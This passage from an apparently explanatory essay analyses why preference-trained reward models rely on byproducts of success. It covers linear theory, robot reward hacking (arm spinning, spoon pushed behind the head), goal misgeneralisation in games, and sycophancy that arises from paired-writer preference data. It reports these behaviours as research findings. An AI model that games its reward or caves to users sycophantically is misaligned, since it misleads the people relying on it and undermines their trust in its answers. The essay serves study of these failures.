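as small as possible. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, $\tilde{\theta}$ is how far the weights have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training holds the model near its start. Setting $\beta = 1$ and starting from zero weights gives the usual way of training a reward model, so the analysis covers that too.

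This has no simple solution in general. Moya and colleagues therefore assume a *local regime*, in which $\beta\,\tilde{\theta}^\top\Delta\phi$ stays well below 1 in size for almost all pairs. There the curve is nearly a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, with an error below 0.02 as long as $z$ is between −1 and 1. The average gradient of the loss is then

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\tilde{\theta}, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top].$$

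The vector $\mu$ holds the winner's average lead on each feature. The second-moment matrix $\Sigma$ records how large the leads are and how they vary together. Training comes to rest where the gradient is zero:

$$\Sigma\,\tilde{\theta}^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

These equations have the same form as the two regression equations above. With one valued feature $c$ and one byproduct $s$, the weight on the byproduct is

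$$\tilde{\theta}_s^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\,\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}.$$

Reliance can come from either term in the numerator. Moya and colleagues call the term with $\mu_s$ *mean bias*, which arises when winning answers have more of the byproduct on average, for example because they are longer. The term with $\Sigma_{cs}$ is *correlation leakage*, which arises when the winner's leads over the loser in length and quality vary together from pair to pair, so some of the weight meant for quality ends up on length. The leakage term has a minus sign, so if winners were not longer than losers on average but length and quality still varied together, the system would learn to prefer short answers.

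The paper's main theorem is that if $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero, the byproduct "generically" gets some weight. The exceptions are the cases where the two terms cancel exactly. According to a footnote, these have measure zero, meaning that a problem picked at random has zero probability of being one of them.

A further theorem is about how much data the system has. Let $J$ measure how well a set of weights does in the new situation where people use the system, let $\theta_{\text{new}}$ be the best weights there, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ the weights that unlimited training data would give, and $\hat{\theta}$ the weights the system actually has. Then its shortfall splits into two parts:

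$$J(\theta_{\text{new}}) - J(\hat{\theta}) = \underbrace{J(\theta_{\text{new}}) - J(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{J(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J(\hat{\theta})}_{\text{estimation}}.$$

More data from the same source shrinks the estimation part roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pairs, apart from a small remainder due to the ridge penalty, but does not change the shift part. In the noisy regression, the average squared error with unlimited data is 0.16. If the byproduct later becomes unrelated to $V$, the same weights give an error of 1.30, which is worse than the 1.0 from always guessing the average. But to a first approximation, relying on the byproduct does no harm if the winner's average lead on each feature stays the same.

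*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* states in its plain-language summary that more training data doesn't fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision changes.

### A case where the byproduct gets no weight

The theorem on data shows that more of the same data leads the system to $\theta_{\text{train}}$. Whether the system comes to rely on a byproduct therefore depends on whether $\theta_{\text{train}}$ gives that byproduct any weight. In one standard case, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ gives the byproduct no weight, however strongly it correlates with the goal.

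Let $D$ be the difference in features between answers A and B before anyone has said which is better. It is arbitrary which answer is called A, so $D$ averages zero. Suppose $D$ follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions), and people prefer A with probability $\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} D)$, where the true weights $\theta^\dagger$ are zero for every byproduct. The winner minus the loser is $D$ if A wins and $-D$ if B wins. Changing the sign of $D$ doesn't change the products in $\Sigma$, so $\Sigma$ is the same before and after labelling. The average lead of the winner is

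$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\big[D\,\big(2\sigma(\theta^{\dagger\top} D) - 1\big)\big].$$

*Stein's lemma* applies to averages of this kind. For a Gaussian $D$ with mean zero and a smooth function $g$, it gives $\mathbb{E}[D\,g(D)] = \Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(D)]$, where $\nabla g$ is the slope of $g$ in each direction. Here the slope is always a positive number times $\theta^\dagger$, so

$$\mu = k\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger, \qquad k = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma'(\theta^{\dagger\top} D)\big] > 0.$$

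Putting this into the paper's own equilibrium equation gives

$$\tilde{\theta}^\star = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,k\,\Sigma\,\theta^\dagger = \frac{2k}{\beta}\,\theta^\dagger.$$

The learned weights are proportional to the true ones, so every byproduct gets zero. For example, suppose the differences in a valued feature and a byproduct each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If winners lead by 0.8 on the valued feature, they lead by $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ on the byproduct. The numerator of the fraction is then $1 \times 0.72 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0$, because mean bias and leakage cancel.

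The theorem allows for this because it excludes exact cancellation. But "generically" applies to $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ that can vary independently, and here they can't. If people judge only by the valued features, $\Sigma$ and their judgements together determine $\mu$, and when the features are Gaussian, the result is always one of the excluded cases.

The result also holds without the straight-line approximation. Suppose people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, using features that the learner can also see. The true weights then make the labels as probable as possible, so with unlimited data and no penalty, ordinary reward-model training finds those weights and gives the byproducts zero weight. This is true however the features are distributed, provided no byproduct is an exact combination of other features. More data does help in this case, because any weight on a byproduct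 is due to chance variation in the sample.

*Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post that presents the paper's results, makes the stronger claim that preference training causes AIs to care about "every feature of actions that correlates with true value" in training. The post assumes a linear score, imperfect correlations, labels that never favor the worse action, unlimited data and the local regime. The case of Gaussian features with always-correct labels counts against this claim. It satisfies the first four assumptions, but the formula that the local regime is meant to justify still gives the byproduct no weight.

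With other distributions, a learner can rely strongly on the byproduct even when the labels are always correct. Suppose the better answer leads on the valued feature by 1 in half of the pairs and by 3 in the other half, while its lead on the byproduct is always 1. Over unlabelled pairs, the correlation between the two differences is about 0.89, almost the same as before. With $\mu_c = 2$, $\mu_s = 1$, $\Sigma_{cc} = 5$, $\Sigma_{cs} = 2$ and $\Sigma_{ss} = 1$, the formula puts all the weight on the byproduct, because the byproduct and the labels both indicate only which answer is better, whereas the valued feature also indicates by how much. The approximation is poor here because $\beta\,\tilde{\theta}^\top\Delta\phi$ reaches 2. Gradient descent on the exact loss would tend towards equal weights on the two features, so the learner would still rely heavily on the worthless byproduct.

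### Where the reliance in the experiments came from

Correlation alone doesn't determine whether a learner comes to rely on a byproduct. In their appendices, Moya and colleagues describe several set-ups for generating their experimental data, and most of them contain a separate reason for the learner to rely on the byproduct.

| Experiment | How the data arise | Why the byproduct can get weight |
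|---|---|---|
| Linear model, no raters | The winner-minus-loser differences come straight from a Gaussian with a non-zero mean | No judgements connect $\mu$ to $\Sigma$ |
| Linear model, raters use both kinds of feature | Valued features and byproducts are independent | The labels respond to the byproducts |
| Linear model, raters use valued features only | Gaussian features with valued features and byproducts correlated | The formula gives none with unlimited data |
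| Reward model for five items | The byproduct differs only when one of the valued features differs too | The comparisons can't separate the two |
| Neural network | Valued features are noisy, and one byproduct is a much cleaner sign of quality | The byproduct predicts better |
| Language model choosing hotels | The byproducts are functions of the hotel's true utility | The model can read utility off them instead of working it out |

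The third row is the case from the previous section. During training, the weight on the byproducts rose above the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high when training stopped. Moya and colleagues attribute this to the model having left the local regime. Slow training may also have contributed, because the first training step moves the weights in the direction of $\mu$, which includes the byproducts, and gradient descent takes a long time to undo this when features are correlated.

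Another linear experiment fits the calculation less well. Its labels also depend only on valued features, and its byproducts have a correlation of 0.75 in training and the opposite sign in the test. Test accuracy levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. The experiment limits the overall size of the weights, which acts like a ridge penalty and can make the learner rely on byproducts. But in a Gaussian model with matched pairs of features, even a very strong penalty would leave accuracy above chance, so the byproducts in this experiment probably carried information about the labels that the valued features lacked.

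The neural network's data are a clear case of the noisy regression. Each example has a hidden quality, which the ten valued features measure with noise of scale 1.0. A separate shortcut feature follows quality with a strength of 6.0 and noise of only 0.15. An estimate of quality from the shortcut would be off by about 0.025, while an estimate from the average of all ten valued features would be off by about 0.32. The best predictor of the labels therefore uses the shortcut heavily. A fixed random network mixes the features, so the learner never receives them separately. When the researchers reversed the correlation, accuracy stayed near 25% whether they had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000.

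These experiments confirm that preference training produces lasting reliance on a byproduct when it is the clearer signal, when it influences the labels, or when the data can't separate it from a valued feature. They provide much weaker evidence that correlation alone is enough.

### How the authors defend their assumptions

Moya and colleagues point out that linear analysis is a standard way to isolate this kind of failure. They measured where the local regime holds and found that, in some cases outside it, correcting for the curve's flattening restores the match with theory. They also stress that the theory doesn't need a Bradley–Terry model of the rater, since it depends only on the statistics $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. That is true of the equilibrium equation, but how people judge still determines what those statistics can be.

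Training can change a real network in more ways than by reweighting a fixed list of features. According to the post, reweighting may be a roughly right description of light training after the main training run, because there is some evidence that models represent features linearly, and adjusting the weights on those features may be the easiest way to reduce the loss. In the paper's tests on neural networks and a small language model, reliance on byproducts followed the same general pattern as in the theory. Both tests used byproducts that were unusually clean signals, so they can't show how a network would behave with byproducts that only correlate with the goal.

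According to the paper, artificial data were necessary because real preference data mix the two kinds of feature in ways nobody can separate. It also cites reports of the same correlations in deployed systems. This is a reasonable defence of the practical conclusion. Real raters do sometimes favour length or agreement for their own sake, and a model can usually detect these more easily than accuracy. Reliance is therefore likely in practice, even though the theorem's conditions don't guarantee it. This also suggests reducing noise as a remedy, which leaves the correlation unchanged. In the noisy regression, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 reduces the byproduct's weight from 0.76 to about 0.05.

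### When more data helps a network

Moya and colleagues' theorem on unlimited data takes the features as given. A neural network has to learn to detect them, and with more data it may get better at detecting the valued feature. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The description consists of a rule and a list of corrections for the labels it gets wrong. A shortcut takes few bits to describe but may need many corrections.

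Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong for 10% of examples at random, while the valued feature takes 10,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per example. The learner should therefore use the shortcut until it has about 21,000 examples, when the corrections begin to exceed the extra 9,900 bits needed to describe the valued feature. Marty and colleagues found on a partly artificial benchmark that neural networks moved from simple to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor.

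Learning the goal despite a shortcut can take many examples. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) is about a task in which the right answer depends on whether exactly one of two particular inputs is on, so neither is useful alone. Earlier work had shown that a small network can learn this task when the number of examples grows only slightly faster than the number of inputs. The new proof shows that this many examples is not enough when the data also contain a simple shortcut.

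In the compression example, the network stops using the shortcut only because the shortcut makes mistakes that the valued feature doesn't. If the shortcut were always right, as redness was in the maze, the longer rule would never save enough bits to make up for its extra length. If the valued feature stayed noisy however well the network learned to detect it, the byproduct would keep saving bits on every new example, so the network would keep relying on it.

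## What happens when a system acts on the wrong feature?

A system that relies on a byproduct of success can still pass its developers' tests. Developers usually hold back some labelled examples from training, then count how many the system classifies correctly. These examples come from the same source as the training examples, so the byproduct accompanies success in them too. A reward model that scored operations by the patients' later tax payments would therefore do well on held-back patients.

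The byproduct starts to matter when a system acts to raise the score, because the outcome with the highest score may be nothing like the examples. For instance, the system could file tax returns for dead patients, which nobody in the hospital's records did.

Even a very accurate reward model can lead a robot to choose an overrated behaviour. Suppose the model scores one in every 1,000 possible behaviours far too high. A random pair of behaviours includes one of these only about 0.2% of the time, so the errors barely lower the model's accuracy on test pairs. But if the robot tries 10,000 behaviours and keeps the one with the highest score, it will almost certainly keep an overrated one.

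Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *extremal Goodhart* for cases where a measure follows the goal in ordinary situations but stops following it in the different kind of situation where the measure is most extreme. In the surgery example, a lower count of cancer cells goes with better health among patients whom surgeons have operated on, but dissolving the patient in acid gives the lowest count of all. Even when the measure still follows the goal, the option with the highest score usually turns out less good than it looked, though still good, because the highest score tends to be partly due to luck. In the extremal case, the outcome can be worse than doing nothing. Researchers often call this *reward hacking*, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes as scoring well on a proxy for the reward and badly on the true reward.

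### Robots that learned from comparisons

Tien and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this problem in systems that learn a reward from comparisons. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot arm moves its tip to a target, feeds a person with a spoon, or scratches an itch on a person's arm. They treated each task's hand-written reward function as the true reward. They got good examples from a robot trained on this reward, and made worse ones by replacing some or all of its actions with random ones. They collected 324 runs, which form 52,326 pairs, and used the true reward to label the better run in each pair.

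A small neural network learned a reward model from these pairs. A new robot then trained for a million steps to score highly under that model, and another trained on the true reward for comparison.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success rate after training on the learned reward | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Success rate after training on the true reward | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
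| Learned score of the robot trained on the learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned score of the robot trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

Every reward model gave a higher score to the less successful robot. Sound reward models would have scored the more successful robots higher, so the robots' poor training alone cannot explain the failures.

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked runs with a folded arm below successful ones. But in the training data, fast movement correlated with slightly higher rewards, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This had little effect on how it ranked the test pairs, because none of the runs included such fast spinning. The robot could then get a high score despite the small weight by spinning its arm extremely fast.

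The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the person's mouth and then past it, behind the head. Let $d$ be how far the spoon is in front of the mouth, so that $d$ is negative behind it. The true reward falls as the distance $|d|$ grows, but the reward model had learned to give higher scores to smaller values of $d$ itself. Both rewards rise as the spoon approaches the mouth from the front. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the true reward falls while the learned reward keeps rising, so the reward model scores a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth above one that is in it.

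The spoon approached from the front in most training runs, so test pairs could hardly reveal this error. If the spoon goes behind the head in 2% of runs, about 4% of pairs include such a run. A reward model that misjudged all of those pairs and no others would still be right about 96% of the time.

Tien and colleagues also tried removing *distractor features*, inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as joint angles. In the reaching task, this greatly improved the robot's performance, which fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors they left in. In the feeding task, it didn't help. There, the reward model computes distance (the valued feature) and signed distance (a byproduct) from the same inputs, so removing the inputs for signed distance would also remove distance.

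The scratching task failed for a different reason. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since the last contact and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all this information but didn't learn to combine it, even with more data, a larger network and no distractors. Adding a single input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched greatly improved performance.

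### When test accuracy points the wrong way

Tien and colleagues found that choosing the reward model with better test results, as a developer normally would, can lead to worse behaviour. In one comparison, reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-back pairs led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

They also trained a reward model for the feeding task on labels from a simulated person who got about 3% of them wrong. They measured how far this model and one trained on perfect labels were from the true reward, ignoring differences that don't affect the best behaviour. Over the situations in the training data, the model with noisy labels was closer to the true reward (0.136 against 0.165). Over the situations that robots reached when they trained on the learned rewards, the model with noisy labels was further away (0.164 against 0.130).

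More data helped in some tasks but not in others. As the number of pairs rose from 780 to 7,140 and then to 52,326, the success rate in feeding rose from 0.06 to 0.44 and then to 0.60. In reaching it rose only from 0.04 to 0.10, and in scratching it stayed near zero. In a simulated running task, the larger datasets produced reward models that ranked robots in roughly the same order as the true reward did. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

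The feeding result also varied between experiments. In a separate comparison, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when its reward model could observe everything relevant, but only 4% of the time when the model couldn't observe the food, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled what was on it.

Two remedies didn't work. The first was to train a network to tell old situations from new ones, and subtract points when it judged that the robot had left the situations in the training data. The robot found ways to exploit this network as well, and its performance got worse. The second was to keep collecting labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers took ten runs from the latest version of the robot, compared them with each other and with the old runs, and briefly retrained the reward model and the robot. Test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed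 badly. The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary.

### Correct rewards and wrong goals

The robots in these tasks failed because their reward models were wrong. Earlier experiments showed that an agent can pursue the wrong goal even if every reward it receives during training is correct. In a new situation, the agent still acts competently, but towards a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

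In the best-known case, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training. When they later put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It did much better when 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

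In another of their games, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, though collecting the extra keys only delayed its reward. Keys are a cause of success, but the agent treated them as if they were valuable in themselves.

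*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed with every episode. During training, a guide often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers brought in a guide that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, even though it could observe each penalty. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which did much less harm. Nobody had designed the agent to show this failure, but its training included a separate task of predicting where the guide was, which may have made following easier to learn.

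An agent can also change its surroundings until the goal it learned no longer earns reward. In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, an agent gets a reward for each tree it cuts down, and trees grow back more slowly when few are left. At first the agent was so bad at cutting that cutting faster always earned more reward. Once it got good at cutting, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, the forest never recovered.

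### Attempts to prevent goal misgeneralisation

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of keeping several possible goals and asking a person which is right. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any rewards. An algorithm then compared these levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person looked at two pictures and chose the reward for reaching the coin.

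After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of new levels. An agent that pursued both candidates without asking got it in 65.4%. An ordinary agent got it in 59.1%, but a simple program that always moved right got it in 55.5%, so the ordinary agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. The results come from a single game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so it is hard for others to check why it worked.

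*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) changes how training levels are chosen. It first explains why including a few levels where the right and wrong goals conflict may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and training stops when the agent's average is within 0.01 of the best possible. If the goals conflict in only 1% of levels, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop before the agent learns the right one.

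Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score there. A second program looks for levels with high regret and gives the agent more of them. If a mouse in a maze always runs to the top left corner, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the program gives it more of those mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, its score is within that margin of the best score under any mixture of the levels.

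In two of the three tasks in the experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of levels separated the two goals. In the third, 1% was enough. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer such levels. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the exact best score for each level. When that score had to be estimated, one version did worse than ordinary training in the task with keys and chests, because the agent rarely reached a high score by chance, which made the estimates too low.

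The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. A reward model like the one in the feeding task would score a spoon behind the head as a great success. The program would then measure no regret there, so it would not show the robot more such cases.

A different approach is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, most of them on one target after another. They then offered each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 combinations. The choices were consistent enough that one score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of new pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas the agents in the earlier test with the yellow gem and the red line mostly followed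 colour. Agents also continued to favour features of their first target after training on a second. Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history with a simple model, though only in small mazes.

Language models can make a similar mistake when they act as agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but its behaviour was also influenced by objects that looked like goals but had no use in the task. The paper suggests this comes from associations in the model's training data, where picking up a key usually means progress in a game.

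### Planted byproducts in language models

When people or programs compare a language model's answers, the better answer is often also longer, more neatly formatted or more agreeable to the user. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) tests how much such features matter by adding them to artificial training data, in 10% of the examples in one version and 90% in the other.

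They trained Llama models of three sizes using three methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the chosen answers, DPO uses preference pairs, and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers individually labelled good or bad. With nine kinds of data, this made 162 trained models. The table gives the average accuracy over the three sizes for five kinds of data, first with 10% and then 90% of examples affected.

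| Planted pattern | Fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: right solutions contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7% | 77.5 → 78.1% | 80.2 → 80.7% |
| Maths: right answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3% | 78.7 → 77.9% | 80.0 → 75.1% |
| Questions on a text: right answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3% | 31.1 → 30.2% | 30.4 → 31.7% |
| Questions on a text: the answer never comes near the start | 43.9 → 32.0% | 30.5 → 30.1% | 30.2 → 29.0% |
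| Questions on a text: the chosen reply is always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8% | 30.9 → 28.4% | 30.7 → 20.0% |

Increasing the byproduct often left accuracy unchanged and sometimes raised it. No training method was best in every case. DPO and KTO did better in maths. Fine-tuning did better on most questions about a text, but it lost the most accuracy when the chosen reply was always "no answer".

The results were probably mixed because some of these byproducts don't prevent a right answer. A model can add a needless date to a correct reply without lowering its accuracy. The maths problems with small answers had an extra step, such as dividing by 20, so a model that did the arithmetic properly would also get a small number. Replying "no answer" to a question that has one is always wrong, and this byproduct greatly reduced accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how byproducts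 affect accuracy than of how often models learn them.

### Length and formatting from a pair of models

Byproducts also get into preference data without anyone planting them. A cheap way to make preference pairs, called *delta learning*, is to have a large and a small language model answer the same prompt and to treat the large model's answer as better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show why the models' habits then predict the label. Suppose a feature such as bullet points appears in a share $p_c$ of the large model's answers and $p_r$ of the small model's. Someone who looks only at this feature, and guesses when it doesn't distinguish the answers, can pick out the chosen answer with accuracy

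$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the large model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the small one in 20%, the accuracy is 80%, even if bullet points don't improve quality. Collecting more pairs doesn't change this, because the same two models write all of them.

Curci and colleagues compared this kind of data with an existing dataset in which many models wrote the answers and another language model judged them. In the existing dataset, the chosen answer was longer in 55% of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the answers, the chosen one was longer in 82% of pairs, with a median difference of 510 characters. Pairs of OLMo 2 models showed no such difference in length, but their formatting still differed. On grade-school maths problems, a simple classifier given only features such as bold type and hash signs scored 83%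 at separating chosen from rejected answers for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance would be 50%.

Models trained on the two-writer data became better at telling chosen from rejected answers than models trained on the existing dataset, but they improved less on other tests. On average, the small model OLMo2-1B gained 4.8 percentage points on those tests after training on the existing dataset and lost 0.1 points after training on the two-writer data. As with the robots, how well the system predicted the labels was not a reliable indication of what it would do.

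This comparison changes both the number of writers and the method of choosing the better answer, so it can't show that length and formatting caused the whole gap. Curci and colleagues therefore made another dataset with nine writers and no judge. Training on it improved the average result for three of the four models, but the gains were well below those from the judged dataset. The answers in this study came from real language models, but the researchers trained the models themselves, with at most 8 billion parameters, so the study is not direct evidence about systems in public use.

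### Agreement that nobody could see in the data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a family of language models closer to such systems, which the Allen Institute for AI has released with its training data. To measure *sycophantic agreement*, they asked a model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged its answers with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The 7-billion-parameter version switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards.

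The chosen answers in the training data agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%). When only one of two answers accepted a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The researchers also couldn't find a small group of examples behind the sycophancy. They used a method that had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by dropping 30,000 pairs, but sycophancy didn't fall even after they dropped 60,000.

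Blank and colleagues trace most of it to the two models that wrote about half of the pairs. Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and under challenge the larger model gave in 22.5 times as often. A random 75,000 of the 125,000 pairs from these two models were enough to produce the full increase. If $p_C(y)$ and $p_R(y)$ are the probabilities that the two models would write an answer $y$, the reward that best explains the labels is

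$$\ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}.$$

The score is high for anything the large model is more likely to write than the small one, and is about 3.1 for behaviour that is 22.5 times as likely. Training can therefore push a model towards giving in, even though the training conversations contain no examples of it. This differs from a model learning to pursue its grader's approval, because no grader rewarded the behaviour.

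Sycophancy is a harmful correlate here, like dementia in the surgery data. Larger models tend to write better answers, and in this study they also tended to give in to users more often. Someone checking individual pairs would notice the better answers but not the sycophancy.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained 15 more models on answers from other pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Training models only to imitate the chosen answers produced less than half the increase that DPO did, which suggests that the contrast with the rejected answers matters. Results from Tülu 3, another open model, also fit the explanation. Its sycophancy fell slightly during training on its official preference data, which came from many writers and a judge. When Blank and colleagues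 replaced the answers in that data with ones from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

All the trained models in the study had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the tests covered only factual multiple-choice questions. Few developers release the data and intermediate model versions needed for such a study, so it is hard to tell how far the same process explains sycophancy in larger commercial systems.

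The clearest evidence comes from an experiment that kept the prompts and answers from the two Qwen models and swapped only the labels. The model trained on the original labels gave in to 35% of challenges, compared with 0.6% for the model trained with the small model's answers labelled as better.

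## How can a cause of success be told from a byproduct?

Records of successful outcomes don't include an experiment like the one in which Blank and colleagues swapped the labels. A feature can correlate with success for four different reasons, and the correlation may look the same in each case. Suppose success means that an operation cured the patient's cancer.

| Why the feature goes with a cure | Example |
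|---|---|
| The feature causes the cure | Surgeons who remove the whole growth cure more patients |
| The cure causes the feature | Cured patients live longer and so pay more tax |
| Something else causes both | Fit patients recover more often, and they also earn more and pay more tax |
| The choice of records links the two | Most successes on file come from an expensive private clinic and most failures from a public hospital, so the cured patients on file pay more tax |

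An AI would cure more people by making surgeons remove more of the growth, but not by raising everyone's taxes, whichever explanation of the tax payments is right.

A shared cause can also make a helpful treatment look harmful. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who treat the most severe cases most aggressively. Suppose 100 patients have a severe cancer and 100 a mild one, with these results:

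| | Aggressive treatment | Gentle treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cancer | 32 of 80 cured (40%) | 4 of 20 cured (20%) |
| Mild cancer | 18 of 20 cured (90%) | 64 of 80 cured (80%) |
| All patients | 50 of 100 cured (50%) | 68 of 100 cured (68%) |

Aggressive treatment works better for both mild and severe cancer, but it looks worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to patients who were likely to die anyway. If the records include severity, an AI can correct for this by averaging each treatment's cure rates for mild and severe cancer, weighted by how common each is. It would then estimate that treating everyone aggressively cures 65% of patients and treating everyone gently cures 50%. If the doctors chose treatments based on an impression that nobody wrote down, the AI can't make this correction.

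### Making everyone say thanks

Suppose surgeons operate on 200 cancer patients and cure 100. Of the cured patients, 90 thank their surgeon, as do 30 of the 100 who were not cured. So 90 of the 120 patients who give thanks (75%) were cured, compared with 10 of the 80 who don't (12.5%).

Now suppose the hospital makes every patient say thanks before going home. All 200 say it and 100 of them are free of cancer, so the chance of a cure is still 50%. Researchers write "do" for a value that someone has set from outside:

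$$P(\text{cure} \mid \text{thanks}) = \frac{90}{120} = 0.75, \qquad P(\text{cure} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{thanks})) = \frac{100}{200} = 0.5.$$

An AI that confused the two numbers would expect to cure 50 more patients by ordering everyone to be grateful.

Thanks are still useful for choosing among past operations. If the AI copies only operations whose patients said thanks, three-quarters of the operations it copies will be successes. But thanks predict success less well once someone interferes with who gives them. If the hospital persuades 40 of the 80 silent patients, picked at random, to say thanks, about 95 of the 160 patients who say it will be free of cancer, or 59%.

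In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call this kind of failure *causal Goodhart*. It occurs when intervening to raise a measure breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Forcing people to say thanks is what they call metric manipulation, because it changes only the measure.

The hospital could also intervene on a step between the cure and the thanks. Patients say thanks when they believe that the operation worked, so the hospital could tell everyone that it did. Or it could act on a shared cause, by making every patient as fit as possible before surgery. This might well cure more people and raise their tax payments. But the patients would no longer differ much in fitness, so tax payments would become a worse guide to who had recovered. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that none of this requires a mistake about the facts, so a hospital that understood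 its patients perfectly could still ruin a measure in these ways.

A language model's reward model can also learn to favour a byproduct of success. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may therefore learn to favour length, and choosing answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

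### The brake light

A system can sometimes learn what causes what by trying things. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this for systems that learn to copy an expert's actions from recordings. In one example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard may learn from the recordings to brake when the light is on. It would then fail to brake for a pedestrian on the road, because the light would be off. An imitator that can't see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian instead, and it drives well.

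A driving experiment in a video game, which de Haan and colleagues quote from earlier work, had a similar result. One imitator received the car's recent path as input and another didn't. The one that received the path predicted the expert's actions better in held-out recordings. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions as the other (6.5 against 3.4).

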